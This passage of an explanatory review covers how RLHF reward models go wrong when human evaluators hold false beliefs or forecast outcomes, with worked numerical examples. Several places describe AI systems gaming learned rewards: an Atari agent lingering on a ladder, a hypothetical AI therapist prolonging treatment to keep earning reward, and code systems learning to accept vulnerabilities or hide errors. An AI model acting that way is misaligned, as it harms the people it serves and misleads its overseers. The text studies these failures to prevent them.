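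Block 4 has a vulnerability that the evaluator missed, so its real features are (1, 0, 0, 1), in the order of the table. Someone inferring the evaluator's values from these features would set the value of a vulnerability plus 3 equal to the rating of 3, and conclude that the evaluator values vulnerabilities at exactly 0. That 0 comes only from the evaluator's oversight, though it looks more informative than the result of the belief-aware calculation, which leaves the value open.

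Suppose a fifth block has the same real features as block 4, but this time the evaluator notices the vulnerability and rates the block −2. The belief-aware calculation gives −2 − 3 = −5 for a vulnerability. Block 4's rating still fits because the evaluator didn't think block 4 had a vulnerability.

Without information about beliefs, blocks 4 and 5 look like identical code with ratings of 3 and −2. A least-squares fit, which minimizes the sum of squared errors, predicts their average, 0.5, for both. The estimated value of a vulnerability is then 0.5 − 3 = −2.5, half of what it should be. A system trained on this value would sometimes accept a vulnerability in exchange for simpler code. For example, it would score a vulnerable block with a simplicity of 3 and a validity of 1 at 3.5, and rank it above a plain, safe block scored at 3. An evaluator who knew about the vulnerability would rate the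 vulnerable block at only 1.

More ratings wouldn't correct this if evaluators kept missing the same share of vulnerabilities. With these numbers, a fit to the real features gives −5 times the share they notice, so if they notice one in ten, the learned value is −0.5. The belief-aware value is −5 whatever the share, as long as they notice some vulnerabilities.

Because the condition concerns the features an evaluator believes are present, even a rating based on a false belief can help reveal the evaluator's values. If the evaluator wrongly thought that a safe block of code had a vulnerability and rated it −2, a developer who knew about the mistake could still infer that the evaluator assigns −5 to a vulnerability. Standard training on the same rating would steer the model away from safe code.

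Lang and Forré mostly assume that evaluators give numerical ratings, whereas choices reveal only the gaps between ratings. In this example the gaps are enough. Blocks 4 and 5 differ only in the believed vulnerability, so the gap of −5 between them gives its value, and comparing the other blocks with block 4 gives the remaining values. But only block 3 has a different validity, so without it the gaps wouldn't show what validity is worth. For choices, Lang and Forré have a general guarantee only if the feature strengths add up to the same total for every observation, and likewise for every trajectory. They say this is unlikely to hold for the internal features of large AI models.

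Knowing something about the values in advance can make up for a missing observation. In another of their examples, a developer wants to learn what kinds of stories a child, Alice, enjoys. If the developer already knows that children like scariness exactly as much as they dislike moral lessons, three stories are enough instead of four. Someone reviewing code could similarly assume that a vulnerability is as bad as a syntax error, and get a value of −2 from the first four blocks. This removes the ambiguity, but the assumption is wrong for this evaluator, and the four ratings would not reveal the mistake.

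The calculation also assumes that values add up. If a vulnerability matters more in code that works than in code that doesn't, a single value for vulnerabilities can't describe what the evaluator wants. Lang and Forré leave such cases to future work, along with a version of Theorem 5.4 for small errors in beliefs about features.

The code example at least shows the effect of one such error. Suppose the developer can't tell which vulnerabilities evaluators noticed, but knows they noticed half. Giving the believed vulnerability a strength of 0.5 in both block 4 and block 5 again produces a best fit of −5. If the developer mistakenly thinks evaluators noticed only a quarter, the best fit is −10.

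Even if evaluators often miss a flaw, a developer can still work out how bad they think it is. To do so, the developer needs to know how often they miss it and have enough examples in which they notice it. If evaluators never believe the flaw is present, their ratings contain no information about how bad they think it is.

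## Beliefs about what happens after the behaviour shown ends

An evaluator who sees every detail of a clip still has to guess what happens next. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) compares two short clips of a fast car near a brick wall. In the first, the car is heading straight for the wall but hasn't reached it. In the second, the car escapes a crash with only a scrape. The scrape is the only bad event in either clip, so someone who judged only the events shown would choose the first. Most people would probably choose the second, because they expect the first car to crash.

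An evaluator's forecast of what happens after a clip ends is a belief, and it can be as wrong as a belief about what the AI did out of sight. Lang and colleagues' method works only if the developer already knows what evaluators believe. With forecasts, the developer can sometimes learn the beliefs from the evaluators' choices instead. This requires the right formula for how people judge an unfinished clip.

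### Four ways to score a clip

Researchers have proposed at least four formulas:

| Score | Formula, with Σ adding over the steps of the clip |
|---|---|
| Partial return | Σ r |
| Cumulative advantage | Σ (Q* − V*) |
| Bootstrapped return | Σ r + V(last state) |
| Advantage under an imagined policy | Σ (Q^π − V^π) |

Here r is the reward at one step, V is the expected return from a state onwards, and Q is the expected return after taking a particular action in that state. The star means the system behaves optimally from then on, and π means it follows whatever policy the evaluator imagines.

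Christiano and colleagues made partial return the standard choice. Knox and colleagues proposed regret, which is cumulative advantage with the sign reversed. Cumulative advantage measures the quality of decisions. The best action in any state has an advantage of 0, and every worse action has a negative advantage. Marklund and Van Roy proposed bootstrapped return, where V is the evaluator's own estimate and may be wrong. Dandekar and colleagues proposed the last formula for evaluators who don't expect the trained system to behave optimally.

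A one-row version of Marklund and Van Roy's grid example, with invented numbers, shows how the formulas differ. The row has seven cells, numbered 0 to 6 from left to right, with a treasure worth 10 in cell 6. The robot starts in cell 1, and each step subtracts 1 from its reward. It takes one step left to cell 0 in clip A, and two steps right to cell 3 in clip B. One evaluator knows that the edges are walls, but the other thinks that a robot leaving on the left reappears on the right, which would put cell 0 next to the treasure.

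| Score | Evaluator who knows about the walls | Evaluator who expects wrapping |
|---|---|---|
| Partial return | A −1, B −2 | A −1, B −2 |
| Cumulative advantage | A −2, B 0 | A 0, B −3 |
| Bootstrapped return | A 3, B 5 | A 8, B 5 |
| Advantage if the robot wastes every other step | A −3, B 2 | A 1, B −4 |

Partial return is the same for both evaluators, so it can't explain why they choose differently. Cumulative advantage and bootstrapped return predict the same choices here because they differ only by the value of the starting cell, which the two clips share. In the last row, both evaluators expect a slow robot, which makes distance from the treasure matter more.

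The formulas also differ in how they score lucky outcomes. Buying a lottery ticket and winning has a high partial return and a high bootstrapped return, but a negative cumulative advantage, because buying the ticket was a bad decision. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either decisions or outcomes, depending on their training and how researchers phrase the question.

There is fairly good evidence that people consider what happens after a clip ends. Knox and colleagues asked online workers to compare clips of a delivery agent on a grid, and cumulative advantage predicted their choices better than partial return did. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) cites this result for both regret and a closely related measure, the change in expected return over the clip. But the task was simple and deterministic, and the researchers had trained the workers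 on it, so the study provides little evidence about people whose forecasts are wrong.

### When a forecast passes for a reward

If evaluators look ahead but the developer assumes they don't, the reward model gives credit to states that merely lead to something good. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) prove an extreme case. Suppose evaluators compare pairs of single steps that share a starting state, and the comparisons link all the states. With unlimited data, standard training then learns the value function V, up to a constant, and treats it as the reward r.

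This can do harm, even though it gives the system credit for making progress. Marklund and colleagues give a small example in which a system waits in an ordinary state until an opportunity comes up. Each step at the opportunity gives a reward of −1. The system can stay there or move on to a goal, which gives a reward of M, and then return to the ordinary state. If the wait averages 100 steps and M is 100, the best policy always moves on and earns an average of (100 − 1) / 102, or about 0.97, per step. The worst policy stays at the opportunity forever and earns −1 per step.

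Suppose the learned reward is correct except that it gives the opportunity a reward of 5, because evaluators know what it leads to. Staying there appears to earn 5 per step, while moving on appears to earn about 1.03. Training therefore picks the worst possible policy, although the mistaken reward is only a twentieth of the goal's reward. The general theorem covers only this three-state example, with a large enough M and a long enough wait. Marklund and colleagues expect similar trouble wherever a system can't return to its goal often but can easily stay just short of it.

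Something like this happened in a 2018 experiment by Ibarz and colleagues, who trained agents to play Atari games using learned rewards. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the agent has to cross a ladder to reach a key, but it climbed to the top rung and stayed there. Marklund and colleagues imagine a more serious case, an AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Human therapists ask patients to resist a compulsion for a minute, then for longer and longer. If the reward model values each short success, the AI can get more reward by repeating the one-minute exercise indefinitely than by curing the patient, because a cured patient would leave.

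*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) gives a more reassuring result for evaluators who judge decisions. If a developer learns the exact advantages and mistakes them for rewards, the best policies stay the same. An agent gains nothing by lingering, because no action has an advantage above 0.

Small errors in the learned advantages can break this protection. If the learned advantages around some loop of states add up to a positive total, the system will circle forever. If every loop has a negative total, the system will favour ending the task, even when it should keep going. Knox and colleagues compared treating the learned advantages as rewards with taking the action that has the highest advantage. The results differed in 75 of 1,080 simulated runs, and the sign of the best loop's total predicted which method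 would do better in 73 of them. The reassuring result also assumes that evaluators understand how the world works. The evaluator who expects wrapping thinks pushing left from cell 0 is an excellent decision, so a robot trained on that opinion will push against the wall.

### Giving the forecast its own term

With bootstrapped return, a developer can learn the evaluators' forecast, V, separately from their reward function, r. The developer fits both to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, then discards V and trains the system on r alone. The system can then plan with its own knowledge of the world.

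The row of cells shows why this can work. Suppose both evaluators compare two clips that start in cell 1 and end in cell 3. In one, the robot goes straight there in two steps. In the other, it first goes left and back, which takes four. Each evaluator expects the same thing to happen after cell 3 in both clips, so that expectation cancels out of the comparison. Both evaluators therefore prefer the direct route by 2, and since it is two steps shorter, each step counts for −1.

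The developer can then return to clips A and B. The total r for clip B is 1 lower than for clip A. The evaluator who expects wrapping prefers A by 3, so must think cell 0 is worth 2 more than cell 3. The other evaluator prefers B by 2, so must think cell 3 is worth 3 more than cell 0. The false belief affects V, and r is the same for both evaluators.

Marklund and Van Roy's alignment theorem generalises this under two axioms:

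1. The evaluator's preferences between complete, endless futures, including gambles between them, follow some reward function. Roughly, the evaluator prefers the future with the higher expected total reward.
2. The evaluator prefers one clip to another exactly when they prefer the complete future they imagine following it. A single imagined policy and a single set of rules for how the world responds must apply after every clip.

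The rules an evaluator imagines can be completely wrong. The only restriction is that the effects of a clip must eventually fade, so that how often the imagined future visits each state in the long run doesn't depend on where it starts.

The theorem is that some pair of functions r and V reproduces all the evaluator's choices between clips, and that in every such pair, r ranks complete futures exactly as the evaluator would.

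To prove the first part, Marklund and Van Roy subtract from each reward the long-run average reward of the imagined future. The expected total then splits into what the robot earned during the clip and what the evaluator expects it to earn from its last state onward. The average depends on the evaluator's beliefs, but it is the same number at every step, so subtracting it doesn't change how the evaluator ranks endless futures.

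The second part uses clips that end in the same state, so that V cancels. Suppose the worst possible step has reward 0, the best has reward 1, and some other step has reward 0.6. A long clip that repeats this other step will beat a clip in which half the steps are the best and half the worst, but lose to one in which 70% are the best and the rest the worst. With long enough clips, such comparisons can locate every reward to any precision, so they determine the reward function up to its scale and an added constant.

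The proof requires V to depend only on the last state, which is a strong assumption about people. Someone who watches a robot move gracefully may conclude that it is skilled and expect more from it afterwards, so their forecast would depend on the whole clip. As a possible extension, Marklund and Van Roy suggest modelling evaluators who learn from what they watch. Their theorem also assumes that evaluators see every state that matters to them, so it doesn't solve the problem of hidden behaviour.

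### Two evaluators with the same goal

Marklund and Van Roy tested the method with two simulated evaluators of a robot on a five-by-five grid. Both wanted the robot to reach the top right corner and stay there, and they valued each step in that corner at 1 and each step elsewhere at 0. Both also thought the robot would move closer to the goal 90% of the time and otherwise stay put. But one believed the robot could pass through a wall and come out on the opposite side, so that evaluator placed a high value on the other corners.

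Each evaluator compared pairs of short random walks, choosing according to the logistic formula. The researchers fitted r and V separately to each evaluator's choices and recovered the shared reward function from both. To make the task harder, they left out walks that ended in the same state. They then needed about 15,000 comparisons to reduce the typical error to 0.1, with rewards scaled from 0 to 1.

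That is a lot of data for a grid with 25 cells. The model had to learn a reward and a value for each cell, so it used about 300 comparisons for each of these 50 numbers. The simulated evaluators also followed the formula perfectly, which real people wouldn't do. The experiment shows that evaluators' false beliefs needn't distort the learned reward function, but it doesn't show that the method would work with a practical amount of data on complicated tasks.

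Learning became much slower when the researchers multiplied one evaluator's forecasts by 2, 4 or 8, because the forecasts then obscured the rewards. Using only pairs that ended in the same state sped up learning, particularly when the forecasts were large. Such pairs should also help when developers pool choices from many people. A single V can't represent the forecasts of two evaluators who disagree about the future, but developers don't need to model forecasts that cancel within each pair.

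### Which models survive which choices

A developer usually won't know which formula evaluators follow. Marklund and Van Roy therefore worked out what happens when the developer assumes one formula and evaluators use another. The table shows whether the learned reward matches what evaluators want, given unlimited data:

| How evaluators choose | Developer assumes partial return | Developer assumes cumulative advantage | Developer assumes bootstrapped return |
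|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | Yes | No | Yes |
| Cumulative advantage, true beliefs | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cumulative advantage, false beliefs | No | No | No |
| Bootstrapped return | No | No | Yes |

The safest option is to assume that evaluators judge behaviour by its bootstrapped return. This works for evaluators who ignore the future, because the fitted value function V can be 0 everywhere. It also works for evaluators who judge decisions correctly, because the model can learn their advantages as rewards, which leaves the best policy unchanged as long as the world works as they think.

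The partial return assumption, that evaluators compare only the reward earned in the behaviour shown, fails when evaluators look ahead, even if their forecasts are right. Suppose one action earns 0 and another earns 0.5, but in most of the comparisons evaluators see, the first action ends in a state worth 1 and the second in a state worth −1. Adding each action's reward to the value of its end state gives scores of 1 and −0.5, so evaluators choose the first action about 82% of the time. If such pairs are common enough in the data, a reward model that assumes partial return will rank the first action higher, even though it earns less.

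The assumption that evaluators judge by cumulative advantage can fail in the opposite direction. In one of Marklund and Van Roy's examples, staying in a good state gives a slightly negative reward and leaving it gives zero, but leaving leads to a bad state where every step gives a reward of -1. Evaluators who count only the reward within a one-step clip prefer leaving. A developer who thinks these evaluators considered the consequences will conclude that leaving is the better decision.

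No model works for evaluators who judge decisions by false beliefs. If a clip shows the robot pushing left from cell 0 and staying where it is, an evaluator who uses bootstrapped return scores the position the robot actually reached. One who uses cumulative advantage scores the decision as if the robot had reappeared next to the treasure, so the mistake becomes part of the score for that step and can't be treated as part of V. Watching the robot hit the wall would probably change the evaluator's mind, but many false beliefs are about events that no clip shows.

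### Why chatbot comparisons are harder

Separating r from V requires clips in which something of value happens. In the row of cells, the developer can learn that each step loses 1 point without ever seeing the treasure, but needs clips in which the robot reaches the treasure to learn that it is worth 10. Otherwise those 10 points appear only in the evaluators' forecasts, mixed with their beliefs about how to reach it.

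Most comparisons between chatbot replies are like clips that never reach the treasure. Knox and colleagues describe each reply as a single step, after which the record stops. In the leaflet example, the town votes on the road long after the evaluator has chosen a leaflet. The score for leaflet A is then:

score = reward from reading A + expected value of what follows A

Each leaflet's text is part of the last state it leads to, so two different replies to the same prompt never end in the same state, and the forecasts never cancel. A developer can move any amount from one term to the other without changing a single predicted choice. The alignment theorem doesn't help, because the data contain none of the comparisons that its proof needs. Marklund and colleagues' result about single steps suggests that standard training will instead learn the evaluators' expectations of how good the consequences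 will be.

Such scores do less damage in a chatbot than in a robot that can linger on a ladder. Knox and colleagues point out that developers usually train language models to maximise the score of each reply on its own, with no credit for later turns. If the score reflects the reply's advantage, the highest-scoring reply is the right choice, and training doesn't reward the chatbot for delaying. But this only helps if evaluators forecast correctly, because the chatbot also learns from mistaken scores, such as the supporter's score for leaflet A. If developers start adding up scores over a long conversation, the AI therapist could again have an incentive to stall.

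Some of what people value happens within the text. A reader can enjoy a joke immediately, and a record of a coding session can show the program passing its tests. Developers could compare two sessions that end with the same working program, one after two clarifying questions and the other after ten, to find out how much users dislike being questioned. To cover consequences outside the conversation, they would have to extend the record, for instance with real or simulated outcomes. Marklund and Van Roy say their approach relies on people being able to judge, at least to some extent, whether a trajectory is meeting their goals.

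### What the trained system will be able to do

When developers can't remove evaluators' forecasts from the data, they need those forecasts to be right. Dandekar and colleagues argue that it can be a mistake for evaluators to imagine the system behaving optimally after the clip, as cumulative advantage assumes, because the trained system may not be capable of optimal behaviour.

In the example of the car on the cliff road, a trained car that copies the clip perfectly may still drive off the cliff further along. The case study reduces this danger to a choice between a safe action, which earns 0, and a risky one, which leads to a state where the system can still win or lose. The risky action is worthwhile only if the trained system will go on to win at least half the time, but an evaluator who expects perfect play will recommend it however often the system would actually win.

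For a fixed set of clip pairs, Dandekar and colleagues define an ideal belief as one that leads evaluators to give the labels that would produce the best system that training on those pairs allows. With unlimited error-free labels and a system capable of any behaviour, evaluators should assume optimal behaviour. With limited data or a limited system, they may do better to assume something worse. Nobody could calculate the ideal belief in practice, and Dandekar and colleagues use it only as a reference point.

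They then ask how much a wrong belief can cost. Suppose an evaluator misjudges the value of one action in one state by δ, compared with the ideal belief. The trained system's expected return is then at most this much lower:

maximum loss = δ / (1 − γ)

The discount factor γ is the weight of a reward one step later relative to the same reward now. If δ is 2, the loss is at most 20 when γ is 0.9 and at most 200 when γ is 0.99.

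The proof relies on the fact that an error of δ in one state can make an evaluator prefer the wrong action there only if the right one is better by less than δ. Each visit to that state therefore reduces the total value by less than δ. In the worst case the system is in that state at every step, and the discounted number of steps is 1 / (1 − γ), so the limit on the total loss is δ / (1 − γ). A tighter version multiplies this limit by the share of discounted time that the system spends in the state. If the share is 5%, a limit of 20 falls to 1. With errors in several states, the simple limit uses the largest δ, while the tighter one adds up the errors, each weighted by the share of discounted time spent in its state.

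This argument assumes that the ideal belief is accurate about what each action is worth to the trained system. It also assumes single-step clips, error-free choices, and a system that stores a separate decision for every state. Dandekar and colleagues extend it to noisy choices, but not to neural networks, where a wrong label in one state can change behaviour in others.

They used a simulation to study a system with limited abilities. A robot crossed a seven-by-seven grid to a goal worth 200, with two cliff cells worth −200 each. Some robots made a random move a fixed share of the time, however well they were trained. Simulated evaluators assumed a particular share and labelled paths accordingly. The table shows the trained robots' average returns:

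| Random moves the evaluator assumes | Actual 0% | Actual 10% | Actual 30% | Actual 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7.92 | 3.11 | −4.07 | −8.45 |
| 10% | 3.49 | 1.47 | −4.92 | −10.91 |
| 30% | 1.71 | −0.88 | −3.70 | −8.18 |
| 50% | 3.47 | −0.32 | −4.14 | −7.36 |

The correct assumption gave the best result in three of the four columns. For the clumsiest robots, labels from evaluators who expected perfection led to paths too close to the cliffs, but the correct assumption improved the return by only 1.09 for the 50% robots and 0.37 for the 30% robots. With 10% random moves, evaluators did better by wrongly assuming perfection. Excessive pessimism did much more harm. When the robot was perfect, assuming 10% random moves lowered its return by 4.43. The results support the idea that evaluators should consider what the system can do, but in this grid overestimating the robot was safer than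 underestimating it.

Real people's choices seem to depend on such beliefs. In Dandekar and colleagues' driving study, people who had watched a simulated car crash chose more cautiously than people who had watched it drive well. The researchers recruited 259 people, who each compared 15 pairs of clips. In one pair, the car either legally overtook a slow driver or waited patiently behind. The researchers kept only the 146 people who strongly preferred, with extreme confidence, normal driving to hitting a guardrail or running a red light. They then randomly dropped eight to get three groups of 46. The third group was a control that had seen no video.

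Cliff's delta, a measure of how far two groups overlap, was 0.31 between the crash group and the good-driving group. If there were no ties, this would mean that a randomly chosen person from the crash group was more cautious than a randomly chosen person from the good-driving group about 65% of the time. The comparisons with the control group were inconclusive (p = 0.229 for the crash group and 0.847 for the good-driving group).

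The researchers kept only extremely confident answers because, in their experience, less confident ones on such platforms often come from people who are rushing. This is sensible, but the videos might have changed which questions people felt extremely confident about, and the groups' averages would then cover different sets of clips. The crash video may also have made people think about danger in general, although participants who had seen it wrote more negatively about the car's own skills, according to ratings by GPT-4. Nobody trained a car on these answers, so the study can't show whether better beliefs would have produced better driving.

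The case for thinking about ability carries over easily to chatbots. In a hypothetical comparison, one reply calculates a child's dose of medicine correctly and another refers the parent to a pharmacist. The first reply is better if the trained chatbot will get such calculations right. If it will often get them wrong, rewarding the first reply teaches it to give dangerous advice. If developers could recover a reward function that penalised wrong doses and then train the chatbot on actual outcomes, it would learn to be careful from its own mistakes. A chatbot that learns only from evaluators' choices depends on the evaluators to anticipate those mistakes.

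Dandekar and colleagues recommend telling evaluators about the system's known limitations, or alternating training with labelling and showing evaluators what the latest version does. The examples have to be representative, because a developer could steer evaluators' choices by showing them selected successes or failures. Even representative examples have a drawback, because they show what the system does now, while the labels will shape what it does later. An evaluator who has just watched an early version fail may choose the cautious option every time, and the system may then never learn a skill it could have learned.

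## Estimating what evaluators believe

Marklund and Van Roy's method can't separate evaluators' forecasts from their values in comparisons of chatbot replies, so a developer who wants to correct for false beliefs about replies needs information from somewhere else. The developer could watch how people pursue a goal that the developer already knows, ask them what they expect, or use an AI model that imitates how they understand a response. Every method relies on an assumption that the data can't fully check:

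| Method | What goes in | What comes out | Assumption that does the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference with a known goal | Actions on several tasks whose rewards the developer knows | Beliefs about what actions do | People act almost optimally, given what they believe |
| Joint inference | Ratings of behaviour, and the real effects of each action | Beliefs and values together | A particular formula for ratings, plus prior guesses about beliefs and values |
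| Asking | Stated probabilities, alongside choices | Beliefs | People report the beliefs they act on |
| Stand-in model | Ratings, and an AI model that imitates the evaluator | Values, without an explicit list of beliefs | The imitation extends to the model's internal representations |

### Watching people pursue a known goal

The developer can calculate the supporter's value from a known belief gap, or the belief gap from a known value. If the developer knows that the supporter gives approval a value of 2, the gap must be 1.2 / 2 = 0.6.

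Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, extend this idea to tasks with many steps. They assume that the probability of choosing an action is proportional to exp(Q), where Q is how good the action seems to the person:

Q(state, action) = expected value of (reward + γ × V(next state))

V is the value of acting well from the next state onwards, and γ is the discount factor. The person calculates the expectation using the rules they imagine, which may be wrong. The algorithm searches for the imagined rules that make the person's recorded actions most probable. It can't learn these rules from what happened after each action, because the results followed the real rules.

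Watching someone do a single task isn't enough to tell what they believe about their actions. Suppose a player has to reach a treasure on the right and keeps pressing the left button. The player may think the buttons are reversed, or may think the left button jumps straight to the treasure, and both beliefs fit the actions equally well. If the treasure then moves one cell closer and the player still presses left, the same jump would have to lead to two different places, whereas reversed buttons explain both tasks. Reddy and colleagues also tried assuming that people only confuse one real action with another, which rules out imaginary jumps from the start.

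In simulations, the estimated rules became more accurate as the number of tasks grew. A standard method for working out what a simulated person wanted on new tasks failed when it assumed the person knew the real rules, but succeeded when it used the estimated rules. Estimating rules and rewards at the same time beat chance but did much worse than estimating the rules first.

Reddy and colleagues also tested 12 people on Lunar Lander, a game in which players fire thrusters to land a spacecraft. Nine landing sites provided nine tasks with known goals. The physics that best explained people's play was slower than the real game's, as though they underestimated gravity. The researchers then built an assistant that worked out where each command would have taken the craft under the imagined physics, and fired the thruster that came closest to that result in the real game. With the assistant, players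 crashed less and landed successfully more often. On a seven-point scale, their agreement that the game carried out their intended actions rose from 2.75 to 5.25.

Nobody knows what the players believed, so this improvement is only indirect evidence. Slower physics would also fit the play of someone who understands the game perfectly but reacts too slowly. Reddy and colleagues acknowledge that people may plan with a simplified picture even when they know the real rules. Their estimates for tasks like this one used at most seven numbers, far fewer than a developer would need to describe what someone believes about medicine or software.

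Developers could adapt the idea to comparisons by giving evaluators a goal. In the leaflet example, they could ask the supporter which leaflet to recommend to a client for whom approval is worth 2. If the supporter chose A 77% of the time, developers would infer a belief gap of 0.6 and could use it to interpret the supporter's own choices. But the supporter may not try as hard for a client. If the client's goal affected the supporter's choices half as strongly, the supporter would choose A 65% of the time. Developers would then infer a gap of 0.3 and mistake this supporter for the keen supporter. The sign of the gap would still be right, because the opponent would recommend leaflet B to this client.

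### Learning beliefs and values together

Often the developer doesn't know the goal either. *What Is It You Really Want of Me?* (Gong and Zhang, 2020) gives the example of a robot vacuum cleaner that gets stuck on hardwood floors, so it sensibly avoids the living room. An owner who doesn't know about the problem gives it a low rating for leaving the room dirty.

Their method estimates both the owner's values and the owner's beliefs about the robot from such ratings. The developer supplies the real effects of the robot's actions and a list of features that might matter to the owner. The method also needs a formula for ratings. Gong and Zhang assume that people imagine how the robot ought to act, given their values and beliefs, and rate it by how closely it matches:

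predicted rating = highest rating × geometric mean of the probabilities that the imagined policy gives to the robot's actions

If the imagined policy gives the robot's two actions probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, their geometric mean is 0.6, so the predicted rating is 3 out of 5. The algorithm starts with prior guesses about values and where each action leads. It then samples many combinations of these guesses and shifts towards those that predict the ratings well while staying fairly close to the priors.

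Gong and Zhang tested this on a seven-by-seven grid with a reward in one corner and a penalty in another. In one test, the simulated evaluator thought the robot's "up" and "down" actions were reversed. Joint inference recovered the rewards with an error of 12.2. A version that assumed the evaluator's beliefs were correct had an error of 26.7 and learned roughly the opposite of what the evaluator wanted.

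Ratings from many positions help separate evaluators' beliefs from their values. Someone who wants the robot in the bottom corner can give much the same ratings as someone who wants it in the top corner but thinks the controls are reversed. Their ratings differ once the robot reaches the top row, where the first person still wants it to press "down" and the second thinks pressing "down" would only push it against the wall. A single choice between two leaflets doesn't allow this kind of comparison.

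Gong and Zhang argue that impossibility results like Armstrong and Mindermann's don't apply to their method, because those results allow any link between what people want and what they do, whereas their own rating formula fixes that link. But they accept that different combinations of beliefs and values may still fit the same ratings. For example, the supporter and the opponent follow the same choice formula and still choose alike. In such cases, the answer depends on the priors, which are what the developer thought likely before seeing any data.

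Their study with real people used a robot that fetches coffee, sometimes in the rain. An umbrella keeps it dry but may make it spill the coffee. One group saw a humanoid robot and the other a wheeled one, with 12 valid participants in each. Before rating anything, people answered one question about their beliefs and one about their values, on five-point scales:

| Question | Wheeled robot | Humanoid robot |
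|---|---|---|
| How much more likely is a spill with the umbrella? | 2.92 | 3.58 |
| How much do you care about the robot getting wet? | 2.83 | 3.67 |

The researchers had made the humanoid less likely to spill, so the groups' beliefs were the reverse of the truth. Joint inference correctly found, from the ratings alone, that the humanoid group expected more spills and cared more about the robot getting wet. The version that assumed correct beliefs found that people cared more about the wheeled robot getting wet. This result is encouraging, but the test only required ranking two small groups on two questions.

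Dandekar and colleagues later presented a choice formula that also includes evaluators' beliefs, but they set those beliefs in their simulations instead of estimating them.

### Asking evaluators what they expect

Gong and Zhang could check their estimates because they had asked people what they believed. Economists can't separate preferences from expectations using choices alone, so they tend to assume that people have particular expectations, such as correct ones. In *Measuring Expectations* (2004), the economist Charles Manski argued that it would be better to ask people for probabilities and use the answers to test or replace such assumptions.

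For the leaflets, a developer would ask each evaluator how likely approval is after A and after B. Answers of 80% and 20% identify the supporter, 40% and 10% the keen supporter, and 20% and 80% the opponent. A five-point scale would rank the groups, as in the coffee study, but wouldn't give the developer the difference of 0.6 needed for the division.

*Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning* (Shaheen, West and Zhang, 2026) provides some of the best evidence on how stated beliefs relate to feedback. The researchers asked 211 people, mostly students, to help plan a route for an elf who wants a cookie and has to avoid holes in the ground. They randomly assigned participants to be told either that the ground was stable or that it was slippery near the holes. The goal was the same for everyone, and nobody saw the elf move, so participants couldn't check what they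 had been told by watching it.

Participants rated how likely the elf was to slip on a path beside the holes. They then gave feedback by choosing between two routes, dragging a planned route to correct it, or placing obstacles that interrupted the elf's plan. People who had read the warning favoured more cautious routes, and the researchers found no significant difference between the three kinds of feedback. A developer who assumed that everyone knew the real risk could have concluded that some people preferred longer routes for their own sake.

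The stated beliefs explained only part of this effect. Everyone had seen pictures of both grassy and icy ground, but the researchers randomly assigned each participant to play on only one. The slip rating accounted for about 56% of the instructions' effect on feedback in the grass group and 33% in the ice group. The rest may reflect beliefs that a single five-point question missed, or participants doing what they thought the researchers wanted. These percentages are valid only if nothing else made people both expect more slipping and choose safer routes. The researchers couldn't guarantee this because they had randomised the instructions, not the beliefs.

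Most preference data contain only evaluators' choices. Shaheen and colleagues have published their data, which contain both stated beliefs and comparisons from the same people, so researchers could test whether correcting for those beliefs recovers the shared goal. Wen and colleagues asked evaluators how confident they were that individual answers were correct, but not which of two answers they preferred.

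Asking evaluators what they believe may change what they choose. An evaluator who has never thought about hidden error messages may become suspicious when asked how likely a silent log is to conceal a failure. Developers can check for this by asking a random half of evaluators before they choose and the other half afterwards, then comparing the two groups' choices.

### Paying for honest probabilities

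Evaluators may also answer carelessly or say what suits them. A proper scoring rule is a payment that people maximise, on average, by reporting the probability they really believe. One example is the quadratic rule, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950. In one version, someone who reports a probability r for an event receives:

payment = 1 − (1 − r)² if the event happens

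payment = 1 − r² if it doesn't

Suppose the person believes that the probability is p. The expected payment is then:

1 − p(1 − r)² − (1 − p)r² = 1 − p(1 − p) − (r − p)²

Only the last term depends on the report, and it is zero when r equals p. Someone who believes the probability is 0.8 expects to earn 0.84 by reporting 0.8, 0.80 by reporting 1, and 0.75 by reporting 0.5. A simpler payment of r if the event happens and 1 − r if it doesn't would reward exaggeration, because the same person would expect 0.68 for an honest report and 0.80 for claiming to be certain.

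The rule works well for beliefs about what an AI did, because the developer can often look up the answer. In the CUDA example, a developer with the full record could ask evaluators how likely it is that something failed when the log is silent, and score their answers immediately. This would give h, which determines whether training rewards hiding errors. The developer should hold back the scores until the evaluators have finished their comparisons, because seeing them could make the evaluators more or less suspicious.

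The calculation assumes that the evaluator cares only about the payment. That assumption fails if money is worth more to them when the event doesn't happen. Suppose the supporter's house will gain value if the town approves the road, so that an extra dollar would matter only half as much to them. The best report for someone who believes 0.8 is then:

0.8 × 1 / (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 2) = 0.67

The supporter understates the chance of approval to earn more if approval is denied, which is when they need the money. This is Baccelli's problem again, since the report reflects both the supporter's probability and how much they value money in each state. Smaller payments wouldn't help, because they wouldn't change the ratio between a dollar's value if approval is granted and its value if approval is denied.

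Evaluators may also care about what the developer does with their answers. Suppose someone would pay 20 cents to have their report count as 1 instead of 0, because a higher report makes training favour a reply they like. If the scoring rule pays up to a dollar, they do best by reporting 0.1 more than they believe. In this case larger payments do help, and paying up to ten dollars reduces the exaggeration to 0.01.

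The scoring rule can even give evaluators a stake in the decision when they had none. Suppose an evaluator who doesn't care about the road thinks approval has an 80% chance after leaflet A and a 5% chance after leaflet B. The developer will send out the leaflet with the higher reported chance, and can score only the forecast for that leaflet. An honest forecast earns 0.84 on average for A but 0.95 for B, because failure is easier to predict. The evaluator can therefore report 0% for A and 5% for B, which makes the developer send out the worse leaflet. The evaluator loses no money for the false report about A, since A is never sent out and its forecast can't be scored. The developer can prevent this by choosing some leaflets at random and paying only for forecasts about those.

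### A model that stands in for the evaluator

Asking evaluators about every relevant feature of every response would take far too long, and they may not be able to list the features they care about. Lang and Forré therefore ask when a developer could replace the evaluator's true belief model with a different one.

A substitute belief model *covers* the true one if, for every set of values the evaluator could have, some weights in the substitute reproduce both the evaluator's rating of every observation and the real return of every trajectory. If the substitute is also complete, meaning that it leaves no ambiguity, any weights that reproduce the ratings give the correct returns (Theorem 3.2). The developer doesn't need to know the evaluator's own features.

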